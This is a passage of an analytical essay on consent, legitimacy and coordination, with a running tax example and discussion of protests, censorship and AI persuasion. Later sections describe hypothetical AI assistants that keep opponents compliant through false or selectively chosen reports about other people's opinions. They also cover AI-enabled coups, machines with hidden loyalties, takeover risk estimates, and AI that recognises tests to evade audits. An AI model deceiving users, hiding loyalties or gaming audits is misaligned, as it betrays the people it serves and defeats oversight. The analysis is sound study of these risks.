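Protesting can also become a habit among people who do it together. Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2020), in *Persistent Political Engagement*, used indirect payments to get randomly chosen Hong Kong students to attend one protest. Those students were more likely to attend another a year later, although their political beliefs had not changed. A tool that gets people to attend one protest may therefore make them more likely to attend others long after they stop using it.

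### Nepal's vote on Discord

Nepal's government fell within two days in September 2025, and young people used a chat platform to help choose its successor. Mulmi (2025) recounts in *From Streets to Discord* that anger over corruption had been building online for weeks when the government banned 26 social media platforms on 4 September. An activist group announced that a channel on Discord, one of the banned platforms, would be the protest's "central communication system". On 8 September security forces killed 19 protesters. The next day crowds burned the parliament and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned.

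The protesters then had no agreed leader. On 10 September, with the army in charge of security, 7,586 people voted on the Discord channel for an interim prime minister, while others watched on YouTube, TikTok and Facebook. Sushila Karki, a former chief justice, won. Balen Shah, the popular mayor of Kathmandu, supported her. Two days later the president appointed her, although the constitution barred her from the post. OPB's *How Gen Z-led protests put Nepal’s 1st female prime minister in power* (2025) reports that the thousands who backed her in Discord polls cited her record against corruption.

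The Discord vote made Karki a focal point for protesters, politicians and generals, who all needed somebody to negotiate with. It could do this because it was public, it gave one name, and nobody had organised a rival vote with comparable attention, even though a few thousand anonymous voters could not speak for a country of about 30 million. The vote alone didn't give her the office, since the president made the appointment and the army had to accept it. Karki's reputation and Shah's support might have been enough without Discord.

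In this account, Mulmi credits people using ordinary apps and does not mention AI. It is unclear how much AI has helped organise the protests of 2025 and 2026. An assistant that summarised the Discord debate for latecomers, or translated it for Nepalis who spoke other languages, could have helped more people take part in the vote. Whoever controlled the assistant would also have had some influence over which candidates people noticed.

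### Users who change what others see

People can also act together through a platform's recommendations without the platform's help. Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026), in *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, surveyed 100 users of platforms that recommend content and found that 32 had engaged with a post, or avoided engaging with it, to influence what other people saw. Some campaigns ask thousands of users to do this for creators thought to be suppressed by the algorithm.

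Fedorova and colleagues model a recommender that can detect only the strongest patterns in users' behaviour. Suppose 900 people like a bestseller and 100 like a book of poems that nobody else reads. In the simplest version of the model, the strength of each pattern is the square root of the number of people who share it, so the strengths are 30 and 10. A recommender that can learn only patterns stronger than 15 will offer everyone the bestseller. If 300 of the bestseller's fans engage with the poems 90 per cent as much as with their own favourite, the weaker pattern rises to about 15.3, and the recommender starts offering the poems to the people who like them. Two hundred fans doing this would not be enough, and if the fans engaged with the poems too much, the recommender would misclassify them as poetry lovers.

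A simulation with data from the book site Goodreads supported the main result. The collective improved recommendations for readers of niche books and barely affected overall accuracy. A platform may not want to stop such campaigns, because they increase the activity it sells to advertisers.

Opponents of a tax could use the same method to make each other's posts more visible, with little risk to each person where liking a post is safe. The government's supporters could also use it, without fear of the police.

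### Censors, monitors and informers

China's censors, like its paid posters, seem more concerned with organising than with complaints. In *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (2013), King, Pan and Roberts collected posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese social media sites before the censors could reach them, then checked which disappeared. Posts that harshly criticised the government were no more likely to disappear than other posts. The censors concentrated on posts about events that might bring people together in the streets, including posts that supported the government.

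Language models can catch plans in coded language that keyword filters miss, and they can read more than people can, so a government might need only minutes to look for calls to act. In February 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to work on a social media monitoring tool. The users said the tool searched for calls to protest about human rights in China and passed reports to the Chinese authorities.

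Even an inaccurate detector of organisers could be useful to a ruler. Suppose it flags 90 per cent of organisers and 1 per cent of everyone else. In a country of ten million people with 1,000 organisers, it would flag 900 organisers and about 100,000 innocent people, too many for the police to investigate. But if an AI then checked everyone on that list using an independent method with the same accuracy, only 810 organisers and about 1,000 innocent people would remain. A ruler willing to jail the innocent people too could arrest everyone left on the list before the first march.

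Arresting organisers early works because movements often depend on the few people who will act first. In Granovetter's crowd of a hundred potential rioters, removing the one person willing to riot alone would stop the other 99 from rioting.

Informers can do as much damage as software. In an anonymous channel like the one in Nepal, a few informers could propose violence to discredit the movement or spread rival dates for the next march. Open debate helps newcomers join, but it also lets the police read the plans.

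### Whom the tools favour

In Russia, protest benefited when most people were on one network, but a single network is also the easiest for the police to watch. Durov said in 2014 that Russia's security service had demanded data on the organisers of the Ukrainian protest groups on VK. He refused, and soon afterwards lost his post and left the country.

Informers are a greater danger to a small plot than to a mass movement. If a twentieth of the 501 people who sign the tax pledge are informers, the ruler will learn all about it, but once it takes effect he can still fine only 100 people. Suppose his 20 officers then use a pledge to organise a mutiny. Eleven have to act together, because any officer who refuses orders will be hanged if ten others stay loyal. One informer among the eleven is therefore enough to get the rest hanged. If each of an officer's ten fellow signers has a one-in-twenty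 chance of being an informer, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one is.

Software that revealed no names until eleven officers had signed would remove the most dangerous part of a plot, which is asking colleagues whether they would join. It would help officers who wanted to seize power as much as those who wanted to stop a massacre. Hadshar's warning about coup plotters therefore matters most for secret tools that need only a few users.

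For mass movements, whether the tools favor challengers or the government depends mainly on whether people can safely take the first step. Where joining a pledge is legal and the courts restrain the police, the tools should help challengers more, since a government already has offices, staff and a chain of command to do the same work. The state has the advantage where it can read people's messages and punish them for signing, because it can stop a movement just by hiding how many people agree, confusing their plans or arresting the people whose example would reassure the others.

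Blocking the tools altogether is riskier for a government than monitoring them. Oli's ban affected millions of people on the same day, and each of them knew that the others had lost access too. The ban gave them a public signal, which the scattered complaints about corruption had not done. The protesters organised on one of the platforms he had banned.

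## Whether obedience held up by expectation is consent

To say that Nepalis withdrew their consent when crowds brought down Oli's government in two days is to assume that they had been consenting while they obeyed. That assumption is doubtful because, in the tax example, all thousand subjects could pay without being deceived about the fines or each other's plans, even though none of them would choose this ruler if they could.

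### Consent, acquiescence and legitimacy

Consent is an act by which one person gives another a permission or right they did not have before. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) compares it to a promise, which also creates duties for the person who makes it. Acquiescence is going along with a power, whatever one thinks of it, because resisting alone would be pointless or leave one worse off. A government is legitimate in the descriptive sense if people believe it has the right to rule, and in the normative sense if it really has that right.

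The thousand taxpayers acquiesce, but they have promised nothing. None of them thinks the ruler is entitled to the money, so he also lacks descriptive legitimacy. If they all hid their opinions and each wrongly thought the others revered him, he would only appear to have it. He might still have normative legitimacy, because a ruler whom nobody would choose could have the right to rule, for instance if nobody else could keep the peace.

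### Hume's sleeping passenger

The English philosopher John Locke (1632–1704) held that people are naturally free and that only their own consent can put them under a government. Few people have ever consented explicitly, so Locke argued that anyone who lives in a country consents tacitly. Hume replied with the example of a man carried aboard a ship while asleep. When the man wakes, his only alternative to obeying the captain is to jump into the sea and drown, so staying aboard doesn't show that he accepts the captain's authority. Hume thought a poor peasant who knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages is hardly freer to leave his country than the man is to leave the ship.

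Hume added that people can consent tacitly only if they think the matter depends on their choice, and most people believe they owe allegiance from birth. He also imagined a usurper whom the people hate, but whose troops are so well disciplined that nobody even complains during his ten or twelve years of rule. When an army restores the rightful prince, the people rejoice. If living quietly under a ruler counted as consent, they would have consented to both men, so such consent can't explain why only the prince has a right to the throne.

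Hume called consent the "best and most sacred" foundation of government where it exists, but thought it almost never does. Even in the Revolution of 1688, he wrote, a majority of seven hundred people decided for nearly ten million, and anyone who refused to submit faced punishment.

People can bind themselves even when the alternative is terrible, so the sleeping passenger does not settle the matter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives as examples patients who buy health insurance and soldiers who promise to lay down their arms if the enemy spares them. The American philosopher A. John Simmons, a leading defender of consent theory, therefore sets several conditions for tacit consent. Everyone must understand the behaviour as consent, it must be clear how and when to give it, and the consequences of refusing must not be too severe. Board members who stay silent when the chair asks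 for objections to a meeting date meet these conditions, but the taxpayers do not, if only because nobody has told them that paying counts as agreeing to anything.

### Hardin on what governments need

Hardin, whose theory explains how mutual expectations keep governments in power, thought that most governments have only acquiescence and need nothing more. In *Interview with Russell Hardin* (Buarque and Lattman-Weltman, 2013), he called acquiescence "the main story" of contemporary democracy. He said that consent is active, like signing the papers for the sale of a house, whereas the party that wins an election will govern "whether I consent or not". He pointed to the roughly 40 per cent of Americans who do not vote and live with the result. Elsewhere, Hardin argued that acquiescing in a constitution usually serves people's interests better than trying to change it.

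The tax example supports Hardin's claim about what governments need in order to survive. It is less certain how much real obedience is acquiescence. Hardin admitted that acquiescence is hard to measure, and non-voters include both contented people and people who despise every party. His claim also leaves open whether a government that survives this way has any right to be obeyed.

### Is paying the tax a form of consent?

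The argument that obedience held up by expectation is not consent starts from the premise that consent must be voluntary, informed and refusable. A taxpayer who refuses alone changes nothing, so she cannot really refuse, and her payment is not consent. Her refusal would even give the ruler 8 more, because she would pay a fine of 10 instead of a tax of 2.

The taxpayers pay under threat of a fine, which seems to make their payment involuntary. But the surrendering soldiers also act under threat, and most people think their promise binds them. A robber's victim does not consent to give up her wallet. One explanation for the difference is that a threat undermines consent only when the person making it has no right to do so. On this view, the fine makes payment involuntary only if the ruler has no right to impose it, and whether he has that right is what the argument is supposed to establish.

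The taxpayers are fully informed. They know the size of the fine, how many people the officers can reach and what the others will do. Their obedience does not depend on ignorance, so giving people accurate information about each other would not by itself turn acquiescence into consent.

It is harder to say whether subjects can refuse. One person's refusal almost never brings down a ruler, but a single vote almost never changes the result of a national election either, and few people conclude that voters cannot consent. What happens to the person who refuses matters more. Someone who declines to sell her house keeps it, while a taxpayer who declines to pay is still subject to the ruler. But a citizen who does not vote is also still subject to the ruler, as Beetham (1991) points out in *The Legitimation of Power*. By this standard, elections do not obtain each citizen's consent to being governed.

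Elections give citizens a way to refuse as a group. If the taxpayers could hold a secret and binding vote, they could remove their ruler without anyone risking a fine. According to Brown (2026), in *Legitimacy, Political Obligation, and Rule of Law beyond the Unitary State*, the philosopher Anna Stilz considers a government legitimate only if people have a channel like this, through which they could revoke its authorisation if it stopped reflecting their shared will. The taxpayers have no such channel, since they can end the tax only if more than 500 of them take a risk at the same time.

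The argument is therefore right about the taxpayers, but mainly because they have not performed an act of consent and have had no safe way to withhold one together. Beetham also does not count obedience as consent, because people can be coerced into obeying. He looks for acts that a society understands as consent, such as swearing an oath, negotiating terms or voting. He argues that even a purely self-interested promise counts, because it still creates a commitment. So if the ruler persuaded his subjects to swear allegiance, he would gain a commitment that a thousand tax payments cannot give him. But if he fined anyone who refused to swear, the oath would fail Simmons's test for the same reason that the payments do.

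According to Miller's *Consent*, Thomas Hobbes, by contrast, thought continued obedience to the laws was enough for consent. Defined this broadly, the word no longer distinguishes a ruler whom people chose from one they want to be rid of.

### Whether a legitimate government needs consent

Simmons thinks a state has legitimate authority only over people who have actually consented to it. On his view, everyone has a right not to have duties imposed on them by others, and only the person who holds that right can give it up. He accepts that existing states generally lack legitimate authority. Liberty Matters' *On Constitutions, Coercion, and Coordination* (2016) describes an earlier version of this position, from the American anarchist Lysander Spooner. Spooner demanded the actual consent of every individual, and concluded that the US government had no legitimate authority.

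Critics take this to show that consent theory asks too much, because anyone could reject a perfectly just state out of spite, or to enjoy its benefits without contributing. Simmons answers with a case in which one country annexes part of another and governs it justly. Many people feel that the annexing country still has no right to rule there, which suggests that governing well is not enough to give a state that right. But people may be reacting to the violence and injustice that nearly always accompany real annexations.

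Hume had a more basic objection to consent theory than the sleeping passenger. If we should obey government because we promised to, we still need a reason to keep promises. Hume's reason was that society could not function otherwise. But society could not function without government either, so we have the same reason to obey directly, and the promise adds nothing. As Edmundson (2025) puts it in *Hume's Critique*, consent theory only shifts the question to why promises bind. Hume's argument gives a stronger reason to have some government than to obey any particular ruler, and he admitted that it is often very hard to say who the lawful ruler is.

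The philosopher Joseph Raz held that authority must serve the people under it. Normally, a person has authority over you if you would act better on the reasons you already have by following their directives than by using your own judgment. Suppose the tax pays for a flood wall, each subject already has reason to contribute, and the ruler's engineers know best what it will cost. On Raz's account, the ruler may then have authority to set the tax without anyone's consent. If the tax pays for his palace, he has no authority to set it, even if all thousand people keep paying forever. Such authority can cover some people and matters but not others. A taxpayer who understood flood walls better than the engineers might not have to defer to them. Raz doubted that any state has as much authority as it claims.

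In Thomas Christiano's counterexample to Raz, George opposes the Nazis but accepts their offer to run a chemical weapons factory because he would do the job worse than anyone else. Following their orders slows production more than anything else he could do, so on Raz's test they seem to have authority over him, which is absurd. In an example from David Estlund, a dictator's child gives orders and the father's government punishes anyone who ignores them. People have an excellent reason to comply, but the child has no authority. The tax ruler is in much the same position. He gives each subject a good reason to pay by ensuring that anyone who refuses alone will be worse off, but the strength of that reason is not evidence that he has a right to the money.

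### Does solving a coordination problem create authority?

Raz also thought that the ability to coordinate people was a major source of political legitimacy, perhaps the main one. Public health and safety depend on many people doing different things, and several plans might work, so goodwill is not enough. In Brown's example, a group building a house gets into trouble if everyone works on the roof and nobody digs the foundations. The law can set one plan and give everyone a part in it. George Klosko and others add a principle of fairness, under which people who benefit from others' compliance should do their share, provided the scheme distributes benefits and burdens fairly enough.

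The critics attack different steps of this argument:

- Robert Nozick imagined neighbours who take turns entertaining everyone over a loudspeaker. Someone who merely hears and enjoys the broadcasts does not owe them a day of her own. Defenders reply that security and justice, unlike entertainment, are things nobody can do without.
- Simmons argues that even an urgent goal does not oblige people to pursue it through the state. A person might do as much for human rights by giving money to Amnesty International.
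- One taxpayer's money makes almost no difference to a large project, so its importance does not obviously give her a reason to pay. The principle of fairness is partly an attempt to supply one.
- Brown accepts the moral principles for the sake of argument but objects that real states lack the unified, hierarchical structure the theory assumes. If the law does not form a coherent plan, obeying it may not produce the promised benefits.

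Even if all these objections failed, the tax ruler would gain little claim to authority. He coordinates his subjects on paying, but they face the choice only because he threatens to fine them, and they would lose less on average if everyone refused. The arbiter in Myerson's game has a better claim, because without her two people may fight over a prize of 9. But if she gives it to her cousin every time, the other person gets nothing from the arrangement and, on the fairness principle, has no obligation to follow it. Solving a coordination problem can support a claim to authority when people would have had the problem anyway and the solution treats them tolerably well.

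### Weber, Beetham and belief in legitimacy

Social scientists mostly study descriptive legitimacy. The German sociologist Max Weber (1864–1920) defined power as legitimate when the people involved believe it is. Beetham calls Weber's influence on the subject "an almost unqualified disaster", because it suggests that governments can create legitimacy through public relations. He argues that Weber's definition, taken to its conclusion, would imply that the communist governments of Eastern Europe fell in 1989 because they had advertised themselves badly.

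Beetham argues instead that power is legitimate to the extent that it follows established rules, that beliefs shared by rulers and ruled can justify those rules, and that the ruled publicly express consent. His example of the second condition is the British electoral system, which became harder to justify to people who believed in representation as results matched parties' shares of the vote less closely. The system therefore lost legitimacy even before most of them noticed. The tax ruler fails the second and third conditions, even if his subjects pay reliably.

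Beetham thinks researchers can check his conditions using public evidence, without looking into "the private recesses of people's minds". This is a weakness when people conceal what they think. He is suspicious of rallies that people attend for rewards or to avoid punishment. But people may also cheer because each wrongly believes the others mean it, and then their cheering is misleading evidence of consent even though nobody has bribed or threatened them.

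The standards by which people judge governments may depend on coordination. Maffettone and Ulas (2019), in *Legitimacy, Metacoordination and Context-Dependence*, develop Allen Buchanan's view that judgments of legitimacy help people converge on which institutions to respect and on what terms. They stress that not every convergence is acceptable, and that the process of reaching it must also meet moral standards. Someone who convinced people that everyone else now accepted rule by decree could change the standard itself, as well as people's opinion of whether a government meets it.

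### Three reports that make people pay

Suppose the taxpayers do have opinions about the tax, and everyone who opposes it is ready to refuse to pay in March if enough others do too. All thousand taxpayers use the same AI assistant, which tells them how much support the tax has. In each of these cases, the opponents conclude that they are outnumbered, and everybody pays.

| Report | Actual supporters | What the assistant tells everyone |
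|---|---|---|
| Honest | 700 | 700 of the 1,000 support the tax |
| False | 300 | 700 of the 1,000 support the tax |
| Selected | 300 | In the northern district, 200 of 250 people support the tax |

Philosophers disagree about what makes an influence manipulative. In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulators try to make people's beliefs, desires or emotions worse by the manipulators' own standards, for example by making them believe something false. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum argued in 2019 that manipulation works by secretly exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

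The honest report is not manipulative on either account, because it gives people an accurate belief and would work just as well if the ruler announced that he was publishing it to discourage refusal. It also saves the 300 opponents money, since refusing together would have cost them 3.33 each on average. But it does not produce consent. The opponents pay because they are outnumbered, and the supporters have expressed support for the tax but have not authorised anyone to collect it. If the assistant would have reported 700 supporters regardless of the true number, its users' belief is correct only by luck.

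The false report is a lie, and it leaves the 700 opponents about 0.57 worse off on average, since each pays 2 and refusing together would have meant an average loss of 1.43. Each payment also misleads the other opponents, because it seems to confirm the false figure. Even if they had signed an agreement to pay, the lie would be a reason to release them from it.

A forecast would be harder to fault for being false. If the assistant tells its users that everyone will pay, and they all believe it, everyone pays and the forecast comes true. If it had forecast that 700 people would refuse, that could have come true in the same way. The assistant has chosen between two possible outcomes for its users without telling them there was a choice. Hidden influence explains this problem better than false belief does.

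The selected report contains no false statement. Only 100 of the 750 people in the other districts support the tax, but readers will assume the north is typical, as the ruler intends. This is manipulation on Noggle's account, because the ruler is trying to make people believe something he knows is false. It also depends on hiding how the district was chosen. If the assistant added that it had picked the north because no other district had a majority in favour, the figure would reassure nobody.

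Selective reporting can also work without creating a false belief. Suppose the assistant reports only that all thousand people paid last month, and leaves out that 700 of them would gladly stop together. Its users draw no wrong conclusion about what their neighbours have done. Learning that the assistant is withholding something might not free them either, because each would still have to be about 93 per cent sure that the other opponents would all refuse with her. Whether the omission wrongs them depends partly on what they can expect of the assistant. An adviser that offers to keep them informed has a duty to tell them how their neighbours feel, though a stranger does not. If the ruler also stopped them from finding out elsewhere, he would be acting like Hume's usurper, who kept his enemies from learning "their number or force".

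### Whether later acceptance puts it right

People often come to accept a power that they first obeyed out of fear. Hume observed that a nation comes, with time, to regard a family of foreign conquerors as its lawful princes. The people then consent willingly, but only because they think the family already has a right to rule, so their consent cannot be the source of that right. Beetham agrees that people may come to accept rules imposed on them, and compares the histories of the two German states after the Second World War. He also warns that power shapes the experience by which people judge it. For example, taxpayers who have never seen a month without the tax may find it hard to imagine one.

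The philosopher Bernard Williams argued that people's acceptance of a justification does not count if the power it is meant to justify coerced them into accepting it. The principle would rule out too much if it covered every kind of influence, since all states help to educate their citizens. A more practical test is whether people would still accept the arrangement if they learned how it came about and could safely reject it. Similarly, the law lets a defrauded buyer choose to keep to the contract, but this counts as her choice only if she knows about the fraud.

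Suppose the subjects learn after a year that the report was false, and vote 600 to 400 by secret ballot to keep the tax. The ruler now has much better grounds for collecting it. Simmons would say that the vote does not bind the 400, and it does not excuse the lie or return what the opponents lost. If the subjects never learn the truth, their growing attachment to the tax may depend on the lie, so it is weak evidence that they would have chosen the tax.

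### Conventions that began in accident or force

A defender of engineered expectations could reply that every convention began in accident or force. Hume thought nearly all governments started with usurpation or conquest, and that all landed property, traced back far enough, rests on fraud or injustice. If a bad origin were enough to discredit an institution, it would discredit nearly all of them. A convention created with misleading reports might then be no worse than the others, and its origin less violent than most.

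The reply works against anyone who judges institutions only by their origins. In *Constitutional Legitimacy*, Barnett instead argues that, without unanimous consent, people have a duty to obey laws only if the procedures for making them give assurance that the laws are not unjust. A constitution that began in conquest could meet that standard today. A government that can secretly misinform citizens about each other would have more difficulty meeting it, because it can keep them from uniting against an unjust law.

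Conventions also differ in what sustains them now. Drivers who learn that an emperor's decree decided which side of the road they use will keep driving on that side, because they still need to match each other. The 700 opponents of the tax would stop paying if they all learned the truth together, so the ruler has to keep deceiving them or keep them apart.

If obedience rests on the needs of society, as Hume argued, people can have a reason to obey even a ruler who came to power by fraud, provided that removing him would cause more harm than keeping him. Hume gave considerable weight to present possession of power because changes of government bring disorder. The same concern for order is a reason not to use false reports to overturn a government that people can already live with.

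## Whether AI could move power without winning consent

The false report kept 700 opponents of the tax paying without changing what any of them thought of it. The claim that AI could do something similar to a whole country is an argument in five steps:

1. A ruler's power over people consists in their compliance.
2. People comply largely because of what they expect others to do.
3. Those expectations follow signals, meaning whatever people see, hear and read about each other.
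4. AI systems increasingly select, summarise or write those signals.
5. So whoever steers the systems, or a system pursuing goals of its own, could change whom people obey while their private wishes stay the same.

The conclusion is only about what is possible, so one realistic case would make it true. Most of the dispute is about how common such cases would be and who could exploit them.

### Objections to the premises

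Rulers can kill people and take their land without the victims' compliance, so the first premise looks false as it stands. Hume answered that the soldiers still have to comply. That answer works only while the soldiers are human, so automated weapons are the most serious threat to the premise.

One objection to the second premise is that many people obey from duty or habit and would keep paying whatever their neighbours did. In the tax example, though, 500 of the 1,000 subjects would have to be dutiful payers before the rest had nothing to gain by refusing together. Nobody has measured how close real countries are to that threshold. People also do not always follow a crowd. The Hong Kong students who learned that more of the others planned to march became less likely to march themselves, so an attempt to steer a protest might have the opposite effect.

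Long experience may shape expectations more than any signal. A taxpayer who has watched her neighbours pay for thirty years will not expect them to stop because of one message, and the false coup reports of 2025 brought down nobody. But her experience covers only the people she knows. *AI as Social Technology*, a 2026 essay by Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how macaques exchange signals of submission. These give the troop a rough shared picture of who would beat whom, which each animal uses to decide whether to fight or give way. Millions of people cannot keep track of each other like this, so they rely on impersonal summaries such as censuses and opinion polls. A citizen can hardly check a national summary against her own life, so she is much easier to mislead about strangers than about neighbours.

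The fourth premise is partly a forecast. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that AI is extremely persuasive in experiments but there is no evidence of it persuading people in the real world. This also counts against the premise, because a false signal has to reach people just as an argument does. In the interview with Qureshi, however, Hadshar expects information to appear so fast that nobody will keep up without AI to filter it. She also thinks that narrower groups, such as journalists and the Supreme Court, may be more important checks on power than the general public. An operator who reached only those groups would leave little trace in studies of mass opinion.

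Even if all four premises hold, influencing signals does not guarantee control over the outcome. The points at which people would switch sides are hidden, rival systems may send other signals, and people who suspect a trick may ignore all of them. These problems hinder people trying to topple a government more than they hinder the government, so the argument is a more convincing warning about entrenching power than about seizing it.

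### What the persuasion trials measured

AI could also move power by changing what people want. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. A ruler who openly persuaded the taxpayers would at least have their agreement.

There is strong evidence that AI can persuade people in conversation. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) asked people in Britain to rate their agreement with a policy before and after discussing it by text with an AI or a human persuader. On a 100-point scale, the AI systems moved people about 14 points more than a chat about a neutral topic did, while elite debaters, including four world champions, moved them about 8 points more. The AI's advantage seems to come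 from the volume of text it produces. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

When people could donate part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, they also gave about 21 pence more after talking to an AI, and about 7 pence more after talking to a professional canvasser. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) likewise found sizable effects on political behaviour. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

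Outside such conversations, the effects may be far smaller. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) assigned 3,160 people to different chatbots for eight weeks. One chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 21. The researchers conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot cannot force its users into such a conversation.

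Both studies measured what participants themselves thought or did. Neither was designed to change what participants believed about other people's opinions, and no participant had to do anything that would succeed only if others did it too. A donation, for example, helps a charity whether or not anyone else gives.

In the tax example, suppose 700 of the thousand subjects oppose the tax, and the ruler's assistant argues with them as effectively as in the second experiment. Eight weeks of quiet argument would win over 7 of them. An open conversation with each would win over 147, leaving 553, which is still enough to make refusing worthwhile. Now suppose the assistant does not try to change their opinions of the tax. Each opponent is 95 per cent sure that the other opponents will all refuse, and thinks that otherwise they will all pay. She needs to be about 93 per cent sure for refusing to be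 worthwhile, so she intends to refuse. If the assistant lowers her confidence to 92 per cent, she pays. If it does this to all 700, they all pay the tax while still opposing it.

The two methods can also reinforce each other. With only 553 opponents left, each would need to be almost 98 per cent sure of the others. A change in expectations need not last for months, since each round of payments renews it.

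Beliefs about others may still be hard to change. The figure shown to the husbands in Riyadh changed what many of them did, but it was true and described men in the same room. People who distrust an assistant might dismiss its account of their neighbours more readily than an argument they can judge for themselves.

### Capability and power

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists, distinguish what an AI system can do from the power it has. A system able to run a ministry will run one only if a government gives it the job. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, they expected people and organisations to stay mainly in control even when AI was far more advanced, and its effects on society to take decades.

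Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) set out their present view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, a statement launching a new research organisation. They call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly it has effects. They see institutions as a source of stability that needs serious reform, and resilience as the most neglected defence against AI's risks. In the tax example, resilience would include ways for subjects to learn about each other that did not all depend on one assistant.

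Their argument gives good reason to doubt that machines will soon replace a country's police, which would take laws, budgets and years of procurement, but less reason to doubt that AI shapes expectations. As Hackenburg and colleagues note, hundreds of millions of people already talk to chatbots each week, so much of the adoption needed to shape expectations has happened. Politics can also change suddenly even if organisations change slowly, as when Nepal's government fell in two days. Institutions depend on people expecting each other to respect them, and those expectations can shift quickly.

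Farrell and Shalizi consider it a category error to treat large AI models as self-motivated agents in the making. They compare AI to markets, bureaucracies and democracy, which all make a complex society manageable by simplifying how it is represented. A statistical model does well on common cases at the expense of rare ones, so it may handle small groups and new situations badly without any sign that it is doing so. A political crisis is rare and new, so an AI assistant's prediction of what the public will do could be least reliable when the most people ask for it. If they all relied on the same mistaken prediction, power could shift without anyone directing the change.

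In *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) instead classify some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, beside people, states and enterprises, because they shape information and coordinate behaviour on a large scale. They say the classification rests on what the systems do and does not require them to be conscious. But a system can coordinate people without gaining anything. A traffic light coordinates thousands of drivers, for example, but has no aims that their behaviour could serve. An AI system would itself gain power only if it had aims of some kind and people's behaviour advanced them.

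Paul Christiano, a leading AI safety researcher who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, told an audience in Toronto in November that there is "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next 3 years" (Wells, 2026, *Driverless*). He meant that AI systems pursuing goals would "call the shots", and that Donald Trump could no more stop them than an ordinary person could stop the US military. The comparison suits Hume's theory, since a president, unlike an ordinary person, has an army whose members expect each other to obey him.

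Christiano also distinguishes capability from power in his estimates. He sees a one-in-three chance that, within a year, AI will be powerful enough to overthrow the government if nobody slows its development (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He thinks an actual takeover in the next year is much less likely (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). If both estimates cover the same period, he expects that such a system, if it existed, would probably not have taken over by the end of that period. These are one expert's judgments, and the gap he sees between capability and power is much narrower than the one Kapoor and colleagues describe.

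### Machines that enforce orders

Hume held that even a sultan had to lead his mamluk soldiers by their opinion. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) describes how this could stop being true. Dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, who can refuse to cooperate. Sufficiently advanced AI systems loyal to one person could replace them, and strikes and civil disobedience might then achieve nothing. The ruler could also replace the people who had helped him take power.

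The tax ruler would not have to replace everyone. Suppose a machine can do whatever one of his officers can, including fining five people and hanging a mutineer, and always obeys him.

| The ruler's force | Can officers safely refuse together? | Can taxpayers gain by refusing together? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 officers | Yes, if at least 11 refuse | Yes, if more than 500 refuse |
| 10 officers and 10 machines | No | Yes, if more than 500 refuse |
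| 41 machines | There are no officers | No |

Ten machines end the risk of mutiny, just as ten officers who always obeyed out of duty would. The machines also let the ruler pay for his force when everyone refuses. If each machine costs 10 to run, the force costs 700 instead of 1,200, which is less than the 1,000 he collects in fines. With 41 machines he can fine 205 people, so refusing leaves subjects worse off than obeying, even if all thousand refuse.

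Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, considers a future in which the powerful no longer need the population. Throughout history, elites have depended on other people for production and military strength. If AI and robots supplied both, elites would have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education. A tax strike would put no pressure on a ruler who didn't need the revenue. Carvalho describes this outcome as unlikely but catastrophic.

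People would still have to decide whom the machines obey. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a military hurriedly buys robots that follow both the law and the head of state, with no clear rule for what to do when the two conflict. Hume's "opinion" could influence that rule, because engineers, generals, legislators and judges might all have a say in it. But they would influence it mainly before the robots entered service, whereas human soldiers can reconsider whether to obey each time they receive an order.

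Automation could also make unlawful rule harder. A human officer who wants to refuse an illegal order has to guess how many others will refuse, but a machine built to reject illegal orders would do so even if everyone else obeyed. Ten machines serving alongside ten human officers could therefore make mutiny by the officers either impossible or safe, depending on the machines' instructions.

Checking those instructions may be difficult. Forethought warns that an AI system could appear to respect the law while secretly serving one person. It recommends auditing systems for such loyalties and buying military AI from several independent suppliers. Christiano warns that AI systems can recognise when they are being tested and adjust their behaviour, which would make audits less reliable (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). If the safeguards failed, Hume's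 claim might still apply to the few people able to change the machines' instructions, but it would no longer apply to the army or the public.

### What a state, a company or an AI system would need

A government starts with an advantage because people already expect each other to obey it, and its offices and uniforms show whose orders count. To stay in power with AI's help, it mainly has to keep discontented people from learning how many of them there are, and it needs either its own AI systems or a company willing to cooperate. If staying in power meant breaking the law, officials would also have to expect each other to carry out orders they knew to be illegal, unless machines could carry them out instead.

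If an AI company announced a tax, few people would expect others to pay it. The company's power comes mostly from what Hardin called exchange. Carvalho suggests that leading AI companies could in effect launch national strikes by denying countries access to critical applications. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a supplier could also decide which positions its models will argue for, and so tilt political contests even when both sides have equal access to the models. But a company keeps its data centres only while courts and police protect its property, so it would need its own enforcers to defy the state. In Forethought's most worrying scenario, a chief executive plants secret loyalties in AI systems that the military later adopts.

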